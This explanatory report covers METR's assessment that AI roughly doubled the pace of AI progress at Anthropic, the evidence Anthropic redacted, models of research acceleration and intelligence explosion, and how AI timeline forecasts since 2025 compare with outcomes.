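The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

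METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80%. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also put AI's contribution at 1.7 times, and moved its forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027.

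METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It let METR state its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

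The conclusion that progress has roughly doubled is the easiest to check because the AECI results are public, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a wide range of supporting evidence for it. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current speedup. The assessment quotes one Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. The finding about bottlenecks is the hardest to check because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

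Outsiders must therefore take the second and third conclusions largely on trust. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." But publishing everything might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what it showed.

### Anthropic's own evidence

According to internal data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

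Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued in July that eight times as much code implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, but many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had only recently become as good as their own. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

Other results in the essay concern research more directly:

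- Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.
- Agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
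- Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Opus 4.5 had managed 51%.

The last result is weaker evidence of research judgment than it looks, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people did badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. In an even mix of the two kinds of moment, they would be better about 42% of the time. An agent that replaced the researcher would have to do well at both kinds.

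In the other two tests, people chose the goal and the way to score it. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. "Dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also counts. In the version of July 8, this has two parts:

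- AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate must also be twice the fastest that the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for much of this doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

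Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). The July revision also clarified that AI must raise the overall pace, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes.

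In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

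In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought METR's assessment showed Anthropic had already met it. METR's estimates fall on both sides of 2, so they don't settle the question. The comparison period runs to October 2025, months after Anthropic's engineers began using coding agents. If those agents were already speeding up research, the acceleration compared with research without AI is larger than METR's figure.

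### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress.

Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers work on the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. In Anthropic's example, training compute still triples, so algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one, at a tripling each year. If algorithms normally provide two thirds of all progress instead of half, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

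Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labor (L) and on the computing power available for experiments (E). Cotra assumed that they matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = constant × L^0.5 × E^0.5

If E stays on its usual path, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labor, and tripling it takes 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing. Suppose total research effort normally has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. If they improve 2.5 times as fast, the effort must double every 4.8 months. Researchers would need an uplift of 6.3 times at the start, 10.5 times after three months and 17.7 times after six. Cotra's estimate for the autumn of 2026 was about 10 times, although she thought it could be much higher or lower.

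This means that each researcher can think, read, write and do everything else ten times faster. That is not the same as giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The result depends heavily on the exponent for labor. The table gives the uplift needed before ideas become harder to find:

| Exponent for labor | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
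|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The formula also treats AI as extra labor and assumes that each unit of experiment compute is as useful as before, but choosing better experiments makes the same chips more productive. On the TasteVal benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 matched an expert who had 2.3 times as much compute. If Anthropic's researchers got the same benefit, algorithms could improve 2.5 times as fast with 2.7 times the labor instead of 6.3 times.

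Cotra noted that the tenfold estimate fits what Anthropic's staff say. Their average estimate in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Under Cotra's assumptions, a 12-fold uplift would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast (√12), and total progress would be about 2.2 times as fast if algorithms normally provide half of it. The 1.7-fold uplift implied by OpenAI's staff survey would raise total progress by only about 15%.

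The match between 10 and 12 is weak support, because the derivation could have produced anything from about 3 to 40. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Participants in a survey that METR (2026) published in May said that AI made them a median of 3 times faster but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, doing work 12 times faster would raise its value 5.6 to 8 times.

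Earlier surveys at Anthropic drew similar doubts. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought this was somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything 4 times faster. METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's February risk report for using a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly.

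### A jump or a steeper slope?

Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos family, arrived during the period of faster progress. They may have caused a one-time jump in scores, with a smaller change in pace than METR estimated. Mowshowitz writes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain because their scores follow the faster trend.

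A jump combined with a smaller change of pace is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) fitted such a trend to the published AECI scores, which it matched quite well. In this fit, scores rose 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised this figure only to 1.69.

The two readings can fit one year's scores almost equally well but imply different gains the next year. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year. With no jump and a pace 1.9 times as fast, they would rise by 28.5 points in each of the next two years. With a one-time jump of 4 points and a pace 1.63 times as fast, they would rise by about 28.5 points in the first year and about 24.5 in the second.

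The scores are also noisy, and dprkay suggested several other influences on the trend:

- **Hiring.** Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one thought it was the biggest factor. Cotra's calculation already allows for the usual growth in staff, so only unusually fast hiring would help explain the change.
- **Delays.** A better model takes time to affect its successors. Researchers have to learn to use it, and the next models still have to go through training.
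- **Benchmarks.** Companies train models with benchmarks in mind, and researchers write new benchmarks in response to the models. Either could distort the trend.

dprkay's own guess was that progress had recently reached about twice the old rate, but had been closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. This is a single reader's analysis of a few public data points, without the evidence that METR saw. It still shows that the published scores alone do not establish a steady doubling since October 2025. Even the lower figure exceeds what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, which Mowshowitz gives as 1.15 to 1.3 times.

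### Would the acceleration feed on itself?

Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. In contrast, Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered METR's assessment strong evidence that AI may fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress may then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. People call this continued acceleration an intelligence explosion.

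An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, even with no increase in computing power. Davidson divided this feedback loop into three stages:

| Stage | What the assessment suggests | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labor | A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labor | Much stronger than he had thought |
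| More labor increases total research effort | Labor sped up progress although compute grew no faster than before | Stronger, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later |
| More effort produces better AI | Some recent progress came more easily than expected, for example from reinforcement learning | A little stronger |

The second stage also matters for Cotra's formula. With equal exponents, 100 times the labor always gives 10 times the pace, no matter how few chips are available for experiments. Some economists hold a much stricter view, that the scarcer input limits progress. Davidson argued that a doubling achieved mainly through labor rules out the strictest versions of this view. It does not rule out a limit that appears only when labor has grown much further, which he had always found more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers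 could not discover or use them without bigger training runs.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how all three stages combine. Suppose one round of improvements doubles the effective research effort, and the next round takes 1.5 times as much work. That next round then takes 75% as long (1.5/2), and if the same ratio holds, the sixth takes 24% as long as the first. But if each round takes three times as much work as the last, each takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows even with AI doing all the research.

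Davidson noted that people who doubt AI's role in the recent speedup should take the third stage more seriously. If extra labor did not cause the faster progress, the same effort must have produced more than before. He remained unsure whether there would be an intelligence explosion, but even without one, he expected full automation to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

### A faster laboratory is not an unsupervised one

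Anthropic could double its rate of progress without any AI doing research on its own. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try many more. In that example, people still have the ideas and decide what the results mean.

Very large gains are also possible under human direction. Anthropic's June essay describes a future in which researchers spend most of their time setting directions, which is currently less than a tenth of the work, and Claude does the rest. Suppose that share is 8%. By Amdahl's law, if AI did the other 92% instantly, a researcher would work 12.5 times as fast (1/0.08) while still making every decision about direction. An average reported uplift of 12-fold is therefore no evidence that AI has begun making those decisions. As long as researchers still did that 8% themselves, no improvement in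 the delegated work could raise the speedup above 12.5-fold.

People also have to check the work. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and it had Claude review every proposed change as well. This kind of review can increase AI autonomy even when people still choose the goals, because an AI is then judging another AI's work.

Brinsa reports that METR mainly describes AI helping people do research, although some employees saw it beginning to work more independently on parts of training new models. The AECI cannot show how common that work is, because it measures only the finished models. Anthropic's policy has separate conditions for AI being able to replace all its researchers and engineers and for AI dramatically accelerating research. The second could be met with every researcher still at work.

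## Forecasts since 2025 and how they have fared

Within two weeks, METR's assessment of Anthropic had led several well-known forecasters to predict earlier dates. They had already made their dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026, and they were often predicting different events. By the end of 2026, enough forecasts had come due to compare them with what happened.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

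The simplest method extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A forecaster chooses the time horizon an AI would need to do a researcher's work, counts the doublings between today's horizon and that one, and multiplies by the doubling time. The hard part is choosing the horizon, since nobody knows whether research requires one of a month, a year or a decade.

Test tasks leave out much of real work, so some forecasters estimate when AI will master a set of tasks and then add time, mostly by guesswork, for the abilities the tasks miss. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to master a research benchmark in January 2027 might add six months for it to learn to work in very large codebases and another six for it to learn to work without quick feedback, which moves the forecast to January 2028.

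Other forecasters model how AI speeds up its own development. If 12 months of progress remain at the ordinary pace and AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the remaining progress takes about 7 months, or less if the speedup keeps growing.

In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Conditional questions help show whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow from it.

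### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combined several of these methods in a detailed story about a fictional company. In the story, AI takes over the company's programming around the start of 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, with each step speeding up the next.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, although a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true. The scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, they were earlier than the authors' medians but still close to the years most of them considered most likely.

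The supporting forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and added time for the abilities it would still lack. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's median was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

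### What happens if each doubling is faster

The time-horizon version gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r months

Suppose today's horizon is 2 hours and the next doubling takes 4 months. Ten doublings would raise the horizon to about 2,000 hours, or one year of full-time work.

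| How much shorter each doubling is than the last | 2 hours to 1 work-year (10 doublings) | 2 hours to 1,000 work-years (20 doublings) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 months | 80 months | Never |
| 5% | 32 months | 51 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 21 months | 26 months | 27 months |

If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the wait for a one-work-year horizon is nearly halved. The choice of target then barely changes the forecast date, because the horizon grows from one work-year to a thousand in about four months.

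The blogger titotal made this assumption a central target of a long critique in June 2025. When doubling times shrink at a fixed rate, the horizon becomes infinite on a date that depends only on T and r, so a model with a one-minute horizon would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as a model with a one-week horizon. The data are also too imprecise to show which rate is right. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.8 months at a rate of 5% and 3.6 months at 10%. That is a difference of about six days, while METR's estimates for individual models are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

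Some shrinkage is plausible. A programmer who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may require several. An infinite horizon is also less absurd than it sounds, because it only means that the AI meets the chosen reliability threshold on tasks of any length. But these arguments don't support any particular rate of shrinkage.

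The authors corrected their model in July 2025. A year later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed this disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons and wrote that it can lead to "vastly different predictions." They also said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to automate coding.

The chart published with the scenario also showed the wrong curve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that 80% time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model when it was set to match the scenario. Measured progress was therefore either well behind *AI 2027* or slightly ahead of it, depending on which curve is used for comparison.

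### Later dates, then earlier ones

Through 2025 the authors mostly moved their dates back. In April, Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work was 2031. In July it was 2033, after corrections to the forecasting model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In November, an early version of a new forecasting model moved it to 2035.

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning might bring 50% time horizons of eight hours by the summer. When GPT-5 came out in August, its horizon was a little over two hours. Progress was still faster than before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

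The new model replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, because of METR's revised tasks and the results for new models. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

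For Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date to hold, the time horizon has to start doubling faster than every 4 months, through AI's help with research or for some other reason. The longest 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, which is 10.4 doublings short of one year. At a constant 4 months per doubling, the horizon would reach one year in autumn 2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree partly because their intuitions differ. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland described one of their biggest disagreements as "a pure vibes-level difference." Kokotajlo felt that the progress of coding agents would lead to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

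### Using uplift instead of task length

In August 2026 the team added two methods that don't use time horizons. In one, the team estimated how an AI company's revenue grows with its models' capabilities and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it automated coding. In the other, which it preferred, the team used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The useful part of uplift would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, or until May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

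| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The target matters much less than with time horizons, but the current uplift and its doubling time are both poorly known. The uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04 come from METR's second trial with programmers, which METR thought understated the benefit. For the doubling time, the AI Futures Project relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later. These figures are not closely comparable, because the first was the median among people chosen for their heavy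 use of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey.

The time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo saw as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own estimates. All three methods depend on the same people's judgment, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

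### All authors move to 2027

Less than three months later, METR's assessment changed the forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive chosen by any of its authors, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

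Their November forecast is about when a company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, which roughly means that it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November all the authors expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

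| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift from each extra point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Sometime in 2027, if the loop accelerates |
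| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The model in the last row simulates many futures under different assumptions, and Lifland and colleagues discarded the runs that didn't match METR's result. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would remain. These runs produced the right speedup, but the assumptions behind it may be wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining runs gave a later date.

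Most of the new forecast depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the total speedup, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. The low end is no higher than the figure used for May, so it would give much less reason to move the date forward.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought forecasters were partly correcting for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. He also warned that small changes in an accelerating trend can move dates a long way, and advised people to prepare for the possibility that nothing decisive would happen in 2027.

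A Superhuman AI Researcher could do the entire job without people, including choosing what to study, but it might still work with them. The definition compares a laboratory staffed only by AI with one staffed only by humans, and a mixed laboratory might be better than both.

### Different events, different dates

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the system would still work under human supervision. Anthropic went further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, made the prediction testable, and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

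In March 2025, Benjamin Todd extrapolated that around 2030 either AI would accelerate research or progress would become much slower. He gave no date for an autonomous researcher.

Dwarkesh Patel had doubted that agents could do most jobs until they learned from experience as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast, but that progress is weaker evidence about AI research, which has no proof checker.

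Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, still expected a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, he gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Someone could hold both views and still expect AI to take over most AI research much sooner, because full automation covers far more work.

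In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much such dates reveal about AI's effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They think the timing of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A forecast that extends a trend from verifiable tasks would give dates that are too early for open-ended ones.

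| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding, followed by superintelligence | The course of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers to the best humans without AI | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Chance somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
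| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

### What surveys of experts add

These forecasters follow AI unusually closely, and most write about it for a living. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys a broader group of scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. In its April and May 2026 survey, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

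For that forecast, the AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Forecasters estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be years after it appeared. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

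The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Experts thought models would more likely than not reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters thought they would by 2028. For the end of 2026, experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

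Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from there, or about six months at METR's 131-day doubling time. METR may have trouble confirming that a model has reached that level, because at the usual ratio between the two horizons its 50% horizon would be 32 to 48 hours, well beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's original tasks.

The survey came before the largest mathematical results of 2026 and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its next round will be a better comparison with the November forecasts.

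### Forecasts that have come due

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd judged that about three of his own early extrapolations were on track and that three or four had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public had expected even slower progress. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

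The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require new ideas.

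Some forecasts expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent public predictions, counted the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 as a hit. It counted three other predictions for 2025 as misses: that AI would write 90% of code, that agents would join the workforce, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year. The prediction about code fits Todd's description of company leaders, since Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026.

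| Prediction | Made by | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 74.5% | Too fast |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | *AI 2027* | Reached by October 2025 | Too fast |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at $18 billion by the end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| AI probably beats FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Thane Ruthenis | 40% | Too fast |
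| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Public forecast in the AI Forecast Ledger | Achieved in July 2025 | Hit |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Did not happen | Too fast |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Todd, in a formal panel forecast | About 3 hours in May 2026 | On track as of October |
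| Largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion | Too slow |

Forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions, while those for 2026 have mostly underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise found that the average forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Todd's claim that almost everyone was too slow is therefore mainly true of 2026 and of mathematics.

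Some forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a 33% score meant solving five. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, but by early March she considered it much too conservative.

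Todd gave two reasons for his mistakes. He had placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a model that improves from 2% to 4% is more likely to improve later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%.

*AI 2027* has done well overall for such a specific story. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. In the scenario, AI automates coding about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 32. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 32 and 49 months, arriving in December 2027 and May 2029. By August 2026, the team had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

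These averages combine very different results. Revenue and data center construction were close to the prediction or ahead of it, but by an early estimate AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Uplift matters most to the scenario, because without it AI cannot speed up its own development. After METR's assessment, the authors placed uplift five months ahead of schedule. Such a large change in less than a year reflects the difficulty of measuring uplift as much as its actual growth.

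The scenario's political predictions did worse. In it, China brings its AI companies together into a national project by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Forecasters can extend trends in computing power and test scores, but Nardo argues that the methods behind the successful technical forecasts often fail in politics.

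Nearly all the forecasts that have come due concern money or tests that a program can score. Few people in 2025 gave a date and a clear standard for AI doing open-ended work alone, so there is little record of who forecasts it well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated that horizons were 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's, a much smaller gap than Naam's 33-fold one. If both estimates are right, the same model's horizon could be 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software than on a company's ordinary work, and a forecast could be accurate for one and years off for the other.
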